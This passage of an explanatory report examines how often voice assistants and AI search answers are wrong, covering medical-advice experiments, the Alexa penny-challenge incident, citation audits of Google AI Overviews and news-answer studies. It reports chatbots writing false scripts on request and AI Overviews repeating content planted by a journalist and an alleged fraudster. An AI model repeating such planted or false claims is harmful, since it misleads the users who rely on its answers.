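### Medical questions to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

The best evidence on what people did with spoken answers predates language models. In the winter of 2017 to 2018, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues had 54 people ask three voice assistants about medical problems in a laboratory (*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, 2018). Twenty-two of the participants had never used a voice assistant before.

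Each participant read a short scenario, handed it back, and questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes. They then said what they would do. One scenario described a person with a headache who was allergic to nuts, had asthma and took a blood thinner. In another, a friend at dinner had trouble breathing and a puffy face. An internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that each reported action could cause.

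| | Alexa (speaker) | Google Assistant (speaker) | Siri (tablet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 136 | 129 | 129 |
| Tasks that ended with a reported action | 11 | 57 | 100 |
| Actions that could cause harm | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| Actions that could cause death | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Median trust, from 1 to 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Participants reached a decision in only 168 of the 394 tasks, or 43%. Of those decisions, 29% could have caused some harm and 16% could have caused death. Of all the tasks, 12% ended in a decision that could have caused some harm. A later paper, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, gives the 29% as a share of queries, which makes the assistants look worse than they were.

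Alexa did the least harm because it hardly ever answered. Siri often displayed a list of web pages that participants could open. They said they trusted Siri most because they could pick a site themselves and see that it had recognised their question. Yet Siri also led to the largest number of potentially harmful decisions, mainly because it led to the most decisions overall. Of the decisions made with Siri, 27% were potentially harmful, compared with 35% for Google Assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The list helped people reach a decision, but there is no clear sign that it made their decisions safer.

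Some errors were bizarre. One participant, playing someone who took the opioid OxyContin for back pain, asked Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. with "chronic back pain" in its name, and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until 10. Another participant told Siri that a man had clutched his chest and fallen down. Siri garbled the sentence, so the participant left out the detail about his chest and asked what to do "if a guy falls down". The participant then planned to keep the man still and bandage any bleeding, and did not mention an ambulance.

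Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases and blamed the assistant alone for 13, the participant alone for 20 and both for 11. In the most common pattern, the participant left out part of the scenario, got a correct reply to the incomplete question, and acted on it. In 2025, Bean and colleagues saw that people still left out important details when using much better systems.

The percentages don't measure how dangerous voice assistants were in everyday use. The researchers wrote scenarios that required several facts and could end badly, and they acknowledge that these scenarios exceeded the assistants' abilities. They also asked the judges to assume the worst, including that a person might repeat the action over time. Nobody in the experiment used an ordinary search engine or relied on their own knowledge, so it is unclear how many of the same mistakes people would have made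 without the assistants.

### What early audits of spoken answers found

Other researchers asked the questions themselves and graded the replies. According to *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, audits on topics from first aid to postpartum depression found that assistants gave incorrect information between 8% and 86% of the time, a range too wide to support any general error rate.

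*A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) found only three papers on misinformation. One tested voice assistants with questions about vaccines. Google Assistant and Siri handled these reasonably well, while Alexa understood fewer of them and was less likely to use authoritative sources. But Google Assistant and Siri mostly showed a link on the screen and said little more than that they had found something on the web. They did well largely because they found pages, and a user who couldn't see the screen would have learned almost nothing.

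For two weeks in autumn 2019, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos asked an Amazon Echo about each day's 20 most popular Google search topics, wording each question in four ways. Alexa gave some reply to 1,024 of the 1,112 questions, and seemed to have recognised the topic in 777 of those cases. It gave a relevant answer 556 times, and 553 of those answers were accurate.

Half of the questions got a relevant answer, and hardly any of those answers were false. When Alexa failed, it usually talked about something else. After a man was killed in a dispute over a chicken sandwich at a Popeyes restaurant, the researchers asked what had happened at Popeyes, and Alexa told them about Popeye, the cartoon sailor. A listener would notice that immediately, so such errors probably mislead few people. Wording also made a difference. When Alexa recognised the topic, "Can you tell me about" it got a relevant answer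 80% of the time, compared with 62% for "What is new with" it.

Listeners usually couldn't tell where an answer came from. The researchers could identify no source for 60% of Alexa's replies to questions it had recognised. In another 15%, Alexa only said that it had found nothing. Excluding that 15%, about 71% of the replies had no identifiable source. Wikipedia supplied most of the rest, and news organisations supplied 1.4% of replies to questions about the news.

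### Do people believe speech more readily?

*Is Hearing Really Believing?*, by Gaiser and Utz, reports two online experiments in Germany, with 399 and 398 people. Half the participants read six short answers laid out like search results, one at a time. The other half heard the same words in Alexa's voice. The questions ranged from the number of bones in the body to what to do on meeting a wolf. Half the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. Participants rated how believable, accurate and authentic each answer seemed, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

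| Average credibility | Read, first experiment | Heard, first experiment | Read, second experiment | Heard, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 5.79 | 5.79 | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Answers with false information | 5.16 | 5.48 | 5.24 | 5.56 |
| Reputable source named | 5.65 | 5.80 | 5.60 | 5.81 |
| No source named | 5.37 | 5.79 | 5.58 | 5.91 |

Overall, people rated the spoken answers about 0.2 points higher in both experiments. The effect was small, but it was concentrated in false answers, whose ratings rose by 0.32 points in each experiment. Speech made little or no difference to how people rated accurate answers.

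The findings about sources are less consistent. In the first experiment, leaving out the source made written answers seem less credible but not spoken ones, which suggested that listeners don't notice a missing source. In the second, leaving it out made almost no difference to written answers either. Listeners did react when they heard the name of a disreputable site, so a spoken source can be useful.

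The experiments compared hearing one answer with reading one answer. Nobody saw a list, so the experiments measure what speech adds to a single answer, but not the combined effect of losing the list and the screen. People who read the false answers still rated them above 5 out of 7, so most of the problem was there without speech. Participants were also listening closely to recordings in a single voice. Someone listening while cooking might be less critical, or might miss part of the answer.

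Utz suggests two reasons for the effect. People in conversation tend to assume that what they hear is true, and speech is harder to process because they can't reread it to find inconsistencies. Both are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. The earlier research that Gaiser and Utz review has mixed results. One study of messaging apps found no significant difference in credibility between audio and text. Some studies of online news found that people judged text more favourably. Another study found that people thought more about what a voice assistant told them than about what a text-based assistant told them.

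Some evidence suggests that speech also affects choices. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, in research by Shwetha Mariadassou and Chris Bechler, product recommendations influenced people more when they heard them than when they read them. This may not carry over to questions with a right answer, because choosing a product is partly a matter of taste.

People can draw conclusions even when the assistant says nothing useful. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) describes a participant who asked Alexa several times who held the home run record for the Seattle Mariners. When it kept failing to answer, she decided the information didn't exist. An assistant that doesn't answer because it misheard the question can therefore leave someone with a false belief.

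A smart speaker that tries to be balanced still has to present one side first, and the order may influence listeners, as it does on a results page. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search*, argue that biases are harder to study in speech because researchers lack an instrument like the eye tracker to show what a listener has taken in. They suggest future experiments using wearable sensors to record physical signs of attention and effort, but they do not test whether the first or last argument has more influence.

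### The penny challenge and other incidents

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge. According to 9to5Mac, Alexa said it had found one on ourcommunitynow.com and told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. This can cause a fire or a severe electric shock.

The web page Alexa cited was a community website's article about a dangerous TikTok craze, as Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug* explains. Fatherly quotes the article's warning, "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!", but the reply that the girl's mother posted stopped before it. The featured snippet that highlighted brie without the words "should avoid" had the same fault, but a reader could see the missing words beside the highlighted ones.

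Alexa named its source, but that is little help to a child who has never heard of the site. The girl's own good sense and a nearby parent protected her. The Daily Beast reported that Amazon had told the BBC it would stop Alexa from recommending the challenge again.

Amazon also drew some of Alexa's answers from its users. Chris Gillard, who studies how technology companies use data, saw obvious pitfalls in this (Fortune, 2019). The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge* pointed out that both the web and the public had already proved unreliable as sources.

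Alexa has also told people that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen. Amazon declined to explain why these answers came from unvetted sources, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Star Tribune as *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen*. The company said Alexa had given the answers only "a small number of times", which outsiders could not check. The answers changed after the Post asked about them.

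A reputable source can make a spoken error more convincing. In October 2024, a reader of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2024) asked Alexa, on an Echo device, whether the recent Northern Lights had been natural. Alexa said that a facility in Alaska had generated them and attributed the answer to "fullfact.org". Full Fact had checked that claim, and Alexa had apparently read it out without the verdict. On a screen, one click would have revealed the mistake, but a listener who trusted Full Fact had good reason to believe the answer.

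Amazon said it was working on the problem, and Alexa soon stopped making the same errors. But when Full Fact tried different questions later that month, Alexa gave false answers and attributed them to other fact checkers (Full Fact, *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers*, 2024). As with Google's early snippets, correcting the reported answers did not fix the underlying cause.

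### Assistants built on language models

Amazon and Google have since rebuilt their assistants around language models. *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (Roepel, 2026) describes Gemini and Alexa+ as two market leaders in the home. Many of the failures above should now be rare. A language model is unlikely to set an alarm in response to a question about opioids and alcohol, and it can put a warning first even if the web page puts it last.

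These assistants can also hold a conversation, which the 2018 versions hardly could. A listener can ask where a claim came from, or whether it still applies to someone who takes a blood thinner. Such questions recover some of what speech removes, but only for people who think to ask them. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary of Franziska Gaiser's doctoral research, reports that people who use smart speakers rarely question the answers. Having to wait for each reply may also discourage follow-up questions. *Alexa+ alla prova* (Moauro, 2026), a test of Alexa+ during its early release in Italy, found that speed was the assistant's weak point.

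Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested three of the new voice products for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They took 20 false claims and put each one to the assistants in three ways: a neutral question about whether it was true, a leading question that assumed it was, and a request for a script presenting it as fact. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* gives the results for each type of prompt, which work out as follows:

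| False claims repeated, out of 20 | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading question | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Request for a false script | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The headline rates of 22% for ChatGPT and 23% for Gemini come mostly from the last row, which covers people who want to produce disinformation and already know the claim is false. The first two rows are the relevant ones for someone who sincerely wants an answer. They show one error in 20 for neutral questions and somewhat more for questions with a false premise, although the numbers are too small to compare ChatGPT with Gemini.

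Alexa+ did best, which Amazon attributes to its safeguards and its partnerships with news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters. Blachez and colleagues point out that the companies don't disclose enough to explain the differences. An assistant with a perfect score on 20 neutral questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%. The scoring also counted refusals as successes, so an assistant that refused every question would have earned a perfect score. But Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, which is more useful than refusing to answer.

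The test covered known falsehoods, mostly about politics and world events, and didn't include Siri. It also didn't measure how often the assistants misheard people, whether they named their sources aloud, or how well they answered everyday questions about medicines. The older assistants did worst in those areas, so the test is only partly reassuring about the new ones.

### People who can't easily use a screen

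Without spoken answers, many people with poor sight, limited use of their hands or difficulty reading would get no answer or have to wait for help. Young children are in a similar position. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos describe a two-week study of children using a Google voice assistant at home, in which 24% of the children's questions were about science and technology.

A list can be the worst reply for someone who relies on voice. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents and Knowledge Graphs for Improving News Search* (2023), a study of news search in assisted living, compared how three older voice assistants responded to German requests for news. When asked to say something about the war in Ukraine, Siri played a four-minute podcast, Alexa gave one fact, and Google Assistant displayed a page of search results. A person who can't read the screen gets no answer from that page, so even Alexa's one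 fact is better.

The earlier formula for when a system should answer helps show how much this matters. Suppose a right answer is worth twice as much to someone who has no easy alternative, and a wrong one does 1.5 times as much harm because they can't easily check it. If harm and benefit were originally equal, the threshold for answering falls from 50% to 43%. In the earlier example about medicines, it falls only from 90% to 87%. The benefit of access is therefore a good reason to answer harmless questions more freely, but it hardly justifies taking more risks with dangerous ones.

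Speech can also deliver a list of results. Many blind people use screen readers, which read a page aloud and let them jump from link to link and speed up the voice. They can get through a list of results in much less than 2 minutes and 40 seconds. A smart speaker usually lacks those controls, so the limit comes from the device as much as from speech.

Access also depends on whether the software recognises the person's speech. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos cite a study that found substantial racial disparities in speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Bickmore and colleagues accepted only native English speakers because the assistants often misheard other people in a pilot, so their results leave out some of the people who had the most trouble getting an answer.

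## How often are generated answers wrong, and why?

Published error rates for generated answers range from about 3% to 45%, mainly because researchers have measured different things. Four measures are easy to confuse:

- Factual accuracy is whether the answer is true.
- Citation support is whether the page cited for a claim in fact says what the claim says.
- Completeness is whether the answer includes the conditions, exceptions and context that the person needs.
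- The answer rate is the share of questions that get a definite answer.

A claim can be true even though its citation doesn't support it. When someone searches for today's weather, an AI Overview may take the correct temperature from Google's live weather data but cite a forecast page that has since changed and now shows a different number. A citation can also fully support a false claim, if the overview accurately repeats a web page that is wrong. And an answer can be true and well cited but incomplete, like the overview on Alka-Seltzer that left out the exception for prescriptions.

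### Do the cited pages support the answer?

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using Google's daily lists of trending queries. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches worded as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Questions made up under 8% of all the searches but 36% of those with an overview.

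These rates depend heavily on the sample. More than half of the trending searches were about sport, where overviews were uncommon. Agarwal and Sen recorded people's ordinary searches a few weeks earlier and found overviews on about 42% of them. The subject also mattered, with overviews on 27% of health searches but only 7.5% of political ones. Google says it holds overviews back on some sensitive subjects, but it doesn't publish its criteria.

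To measure citation support, the researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 single-fact claims. The model then compared each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

| What the cited pages showed | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Support in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. |
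| Conflict between the pages | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |
| Contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages said it would only loop around it) |
| No mention | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims. Most of these claims were missing from the cited pages but not necessarily false. For example, tickets for Coachella may well have been on sale at AXS. Weather forecasts caused many of the apparent failures in the climate category, where only 48% of claims had support.

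The researchers also didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Even the 2.7% isn't a falsehood rate, because the cited page may be wrong rather than the overview. Conversely, the 89% of claims with support may include some false ones that the overview copied correctly from an inaccurate page.

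The result also looks different when it is counted by answer instead of by claim. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims in AI Overviews, but the average overview made about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. That share would have been nearly 80% if the unsupported claims had been spread at random, but they tended to cluster in the same overviews.

A language model did the checking, which is a weakness, but two people who reviewed 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98. In neither of the two errors had the model rejected a supported claim. The method was worse at finding claims, and missed about a sixth of the facts in the overviews that people examined.

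Citation support has probably improved since the first answer engines. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements made by four answer engines. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 89%, because the two studies used different questions, systems and units of text.

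### Which sources do the systems choose?

Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of sites cited in overviews with that of the ordinary links on the same page, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings. Reuters scores 1, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for first-page links. Part of the gap arises because social media, video sites and forums made up half of the first-page links but only 14% of the overviews' citations.

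An average over the whole page includes many links that few people ever look at, as there were about 32 on each page. The comparison changes near the top:

| Ordinary links included | Average score of ordinary links | Average score of the overview's citations |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
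| Whole page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

The first link came from a slightly more credible site than the overview's sources did. The overview therefore doesn't offer more credible sources to someone who would have clicked on that link, but it offers much more credible ones to someone who would have scrolled down to a forum or a video. The differences near the top are small, and only 60% of the overviews' citations and 49% of the first-page links had credibility scores. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which sorted sites into broad classes instead of scoring them individually, found that overviews cited less credible sources than traditional search returned.

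Nearly 30% of the domains cited in an overview didn't appear elsewhere on the first page. They scored slightly higher than the others, so Google wasn't adding poor sources. But a person who checks the overview against the list of results instead of its citations will often be reading different sites from the ones it cites.

Other systems draw on different parts of the web. Huang and colleagues ran 11,000 real Google queries through several systems, including AI Overviews and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that could search. GPT-4o-mini took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference sites and only 0.1% from social media. For AI Overviews, the figures were about 10% and 8.5%. The researchers call this "answer bubbles", because people who ask the same question get answers drawn from different sources and don't see what another system would have shown them. GPT-4o-mini was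 already a small, old model in 2026, so the details may not apply to current chatbots.

A varied list of citations can also make an answer's sources seem more varied than they are. Forum and social media pages cited in an AI Overview supported its claims 22 percentage points less than the average page cited with them. Google listed these pages but took much of the substance from elsewhere.

### How often is the answer right?

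The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test the factual accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. According to the Times article, which the Miami Herald carried as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, Oumi ran 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers, through Google in October 2025. It repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had moved AI Overviews to a newer model.

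| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the right answer | 85% | 91% |
| Right answers that the cited sources didn't fully support | 37% | 56% |

Google's answers became more accurate but harder to check. In October, about 54% of overviews were both right and fully supported. By February, the share had fallen to 39%, according to Oumi.

Oumi found that the sources supported only 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in Xu and colleagues' study of trending searches. The two studies used different questions and methods. Google's citations often link to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi compared the overview with only those passages, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. Oumi's figure is therefore closer to what readers would find if they followed the link and checked only that passage, and the 89% figure is closer to what they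 would find if they read the whole page.

The 91% covers only the fact each question asked for. An overview could give the right year for an event, add a false detail about it, and still count as correct. Oumi sells tools for detecting unsupported claims, so it has an interest in finding many. It checked its software's verdicts by hand, but on a small sample. For example, it reports almost no errors in the verdicts on 25 accurate overviews.

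Google found in its own tests that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without search. Google says AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results first. Models have also improved since February. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Those tests measured the model, not AI Overviews, but they suggest that the 9% error rate may already be an overestimate for Google's current answers.

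### Answers about the news

The highest of the well-known error rates, 45%, comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced the answers in May and June 2025.

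The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Because the 45% combines several kinds of problem, the 20% for accuracy is the closest to an ordinary error rate. Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three.

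The type of question made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The figure was 47% for the changing death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar and 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war, which is partly a matter of judgement.

Each question also told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people would add that instruction, and it may have caused sourcing problems that most users wouldn't meet. The raters were judging how AI companies had used their employers' work, and those employers are campaigning for more control over that use. That doesn't make their ratings wrong, but other people might have counted fewer problems as significant.

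On the BBC's own questions, the share of assistants' answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round of research, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. Refusals fell from 3% of questions to 0.5% over the same period. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure, although the answers behind it were by then a year old and are better evidence about the assistants of mid-2025 than about those of late 2026.

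Attribution was a weakness of early search chatbots too. Xu and colleagues cite an audit in which ChatGPT Search confidently credited material to the wrong source in most of the cases tested.

### When non-answers count as errors

A system can raise its accuracy by answering only the questions that are easy for it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*. They used 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs to compare nine systems: three search engines, the AI summaries on those engines, and three language models without web access. They collected the search results and summaries between January and March 2026.

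To get an answer from a ranked list, they simulated a "lazy" user who reads down the page and accepts the first clear yes or no. Four of the nine systems show the pattern:

| | Right when it gave a clear answer | Right, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's ranked list | 75.2% | 71.8% | 23.7% | 4.5% |
| Baidu's AI summary | 73.8% | 58.4% | 20.7% | 20.9% |
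| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 55.3% | 20.3% | 24.4% |
| Qwen-Max | 78.9% | 33.7% | 9.0% | 57.3% |

Qwen-Max ranks first of the nine in the table's first column and last in the second. Which ranking matters depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. By these figures, Qwen-Max would serve people better than Baidu's list if a wrong answer did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a right one did good. That may be true of questions about medicines, but hardly of questions about films.

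None of these systems did very well. The right answer was "yes" for 69% of the questions, so a system that always answered "yes" would have been right nearly as often as Baidu's list. When the right answer was "no", the simulated list users were right 32% to 45% of the time. AI summaries seem to have done somewhat better on those questions, but still scored below 60%. Web pages that state a claim is true are probably easier to find than pages that deny it, as Google discovered with its snippet about Snoopy and Lincoln.

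The study has some weaknesses. Language models derived the correct answers from passages in an existing dataset and also labeled each search result as meaning yes or no. On a sample of search results, people agreed with those labels 80% of the time. The three language models tested had no web access, so their results are weak evidence about chatbots that search before answering.

### Misread pages and weak sources

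A generated answer can be wrong even when the system finds a good page. One of Oumi's questions was when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview said there was no record of him joining, even though it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him among its 165 members. Another question was which river lies to the west of Goldsboro, a city in North Carolina. The correct answer was the Little River, but the overview named the Neuse River, even though Google had found a suitable tourism site.

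Models can also merge two people or organisations with similar names, attaching facts about one to the other. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) describes a Munich court's ruling against Google over a confusion of this kind involving publishers. Each fact in such an answer may be true of one of the two, so a reader who doesn't know that both exist has little reason to be suspicious.

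In other cases, the sources themselves are poor. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day. The overview cited three pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A person who opened all three would at least have noticed that the date was uncertain.

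Social media is probably not the main cause of errors like this. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in Oumi's test, but overviews cited Facebook only slightly more often when they were wrong (7% of the time) than when they were right (5%). Xu and colleagues likewise found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims. Better sources would have helped with the museum error, but not with the one about Yo-Yo Ma.

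A respectable publisher can also be the wrong source for a question. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated one of the station's satirical segments as evidence and repeated a lewd joke from it. It linked to an unrelated Telegraph video.

Some answers are wrong because the facts have changed. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story implying that the wrestler Hulk Hogan was dead and asked Google when he had died. According to the overview, there were no credible reports of his death. Just below it, the ranked list included a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death", so Punwasi could see that the overview was wrong without opening anything.

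### Questions that assume the answer

The wording of a question affects which pages a system finds and which ideas its answers present as reasonable. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) presents research by Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam on two conspiracy theories: that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to control the weather, and that "15-minute cities", a planning idea about having shops and services close to home, are a plot to monitor and confine residents.

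The researchers collected Google results for a week in January 2026, using both neutral searches and ones a believer in the conspiracy theory might type, such as "15 minute city segregation". The loaded searches produced noticeably different overviews. Most of these still rejected the theory, though often with little more than a statement that it was misinformation.

The older chemtrails theory caused few problems, but 12.5% of the overviews on 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. A search about "control" returned an overview that described critics as focused on "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". The difference may be due to the age of the chemtrails theory. Google moved the worst results on it down after researchers criticised them in 2015, and debunkers have had decades to write about it.

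The ranked lists for loaded searches also contained YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. An overview that weakly rejects a theory may be better than a list headed by a video promoting it. The researchers looked at only two theories and designed some of the searches to reflect belief in them, so the 12.5% figure can't be generalized to ordinary questions.

### Qualifications that disappear

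Missing caveats are harder to count than false statements because most audits check only the claims in an answer. In the study of trending searches, health had the highest citation support of any subject, at 94.8%. But an overview that correctly gave the usual dose of a medicine and left out who shouldn't take it would still get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues looked for this kind of loss by counting tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the text that GPT-4o-mini wrote without searching, 1.5% when it could search, and 1.0% in AI Overviews, which is 60% lower than the first figure. The researchers worry that this makes uncertain information sound settled.

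The comparison is between answers written with search and answers written without it, so it doesn't show whether answers sound more certain than the pages they cite. A model that has just read a relevant page may be justified in being more certain than one relying on memory. Words that express certainty, such as "always", also fell from 1.0% of the text to 0.7% and 0.5%. AI Overviews use short, plain sentences, which probably leave less room for words expressing either certainty or doubt.

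*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) is better evidence of what gets lost, because it compared answers from Reddit's own AI search, Reddit Answers, with their sources. The researchers asked 10,000 questions, three times each, on subjects such as health, money and relationships. The system favoured comments that were already prominent and those written in a formal or directive style. It was less likely to pick personal accounts, and when it did use them, the words "I" and "my" became much rarer in the answer. If "this cream gave me a rash" becomes "this cream can cause a rash", readers can no longer tell that the evidence is one person's experience.

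Lost context matters most when the person asking is vulnerable. A Guardian investigation, cited by Oumi, reported that misleading health advice in AI Overviews had put people at risk of harm. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes tests by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts. The group found inaccurate answers and poor handling of searches about mental health crises, and rated Google's AI search an "unacceptable risk" for children. Google disputes the report. These investigations show that serious failures occur, but not how common they are, because the investigators were looking for failures.

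### False content written for machines to find

Systems that draw on the open web can repeat claims published to mislead. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, demonstrated this by publishing a post about a hot-dog-eating contest that he had invented and claimed to have won. A day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited the contest. Google replied that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". This objection has some merit, because nobody else had written about the subject, so Google had little to compare his post with.

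A criminal case from 2026 involves a much more realistic search. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that the FBI alleges an Oregon man posed as an American football player for the San Francisco 49ers, and that he and an accomplice defrauded at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. The court document says that, because of his false social media posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a real player. He also appears to have shared a screenshot of an AI Overview that said so.

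These are allegations, and according to the document, search engines were at fault as well as AI. But they show a weakness in the advice to check before trusting someone. The women did check, and some apparently got the man's own story back, reworded by Google. A list of links would have shown that the claim came from his social media accounts, which might have made it less convincing. Checking whether the cited sources support the answer wouldn't catch the error, because he did say in those posts that he played for the 49ers.

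### Compared with what?

An error rate of 9% can't show whether AI Overviews leave people better or worse informed. The Decoder points out that Oumi didn't test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results, which also contain mistakes. The broadcasters also didn't ask their journalists to rate human-written news reports by the same criteria, and some of those reports would presumably have had significant issues too.

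Some evidence allows a comparison with lists. Liu and colleagues' simulated user was wrong about a quarter of the time when a Chinese search engine's list gave a clear answer, almost the same rate as with the AI summaries. In the California audit, 7% of ordinary top results about members of Congress were misleading. These figures come from different countries and kinds of question, so neither can be used as the missing baseline for Oumi's 9%.

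The earlier rough estimates were that people accept mistakes 77% of the time with a list and 86% of the time with an overview. At those rates, an overview that is wrong 9% of the time would mislead fewer people than a list if they would have got a wrong answer from the list more than about 10% of the time. That seems quite possible for obscure facts. The objection applies less to links that don't support their claims, because those are faults whatever the alternative.

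A Google spokesperson also objected to the questions, saying that SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The Decoder adds that OpenAI built the test from questions that at least one AI model had failed, which raises the error rate. Google prefers a smaller version with corrected answers, but Oumi notes that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by at most about three percentage points.

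This objection is fair, and 9% is probably too high for everyday searches. The objection matters less for the change over time, since Oumi used the same questions in both rounds. SimpleQA is also easy in one respect, because every question has a short answer that doesn't change. It leaves out advice, disputed subjects and breaking news, where the broadcasters found the most problems.

### Wrong answers per day

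Small error rates become very large numbers at Google's scale. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, turned Oumi's result into a daily count by assuming that Google handles 5 trillion searches a year, that half of them produce an overview, and that 9% of overviews are wrong:

5 trillion × 0.50 × 0.09 ÷ 365 ≈ 616 million wrong answers a day

The first number is fairly reliable, but the others are not. Xu and colleagues found overviews on only 13.7% of trending searches, and the error rate comes from a test built from difficult questions. The next table shows how much the total changes with a lower overview rate and an invented error rate of 3%.

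| | 9% of overviews wrong | 3% of overviews wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews on 50% of searches | 616 million a day | 205 million a day |
| Overviews on 13.7% of searches | 169 million a day | 56 million a day |

The highest estimate is eleven times the lowest. None of the estimates measures how many people were misled or accounts for how serious each mistake was. Any service that answers billions of questions a day will make millions of mistakes, so even an accurate count of mistakes wouldn't show whether people would do better without the service.

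## Who is answerable for a wrong answer?

When a false statement appears on an ordinary web page, its victim can usually tell whom to blame, because the author wrote it and the search engine only linked to it. The rules for search engines in the United States and Europe depend on that distinction, and they become harder to apply when the search engine's own software writes the answer.

### Authors and intermediaries

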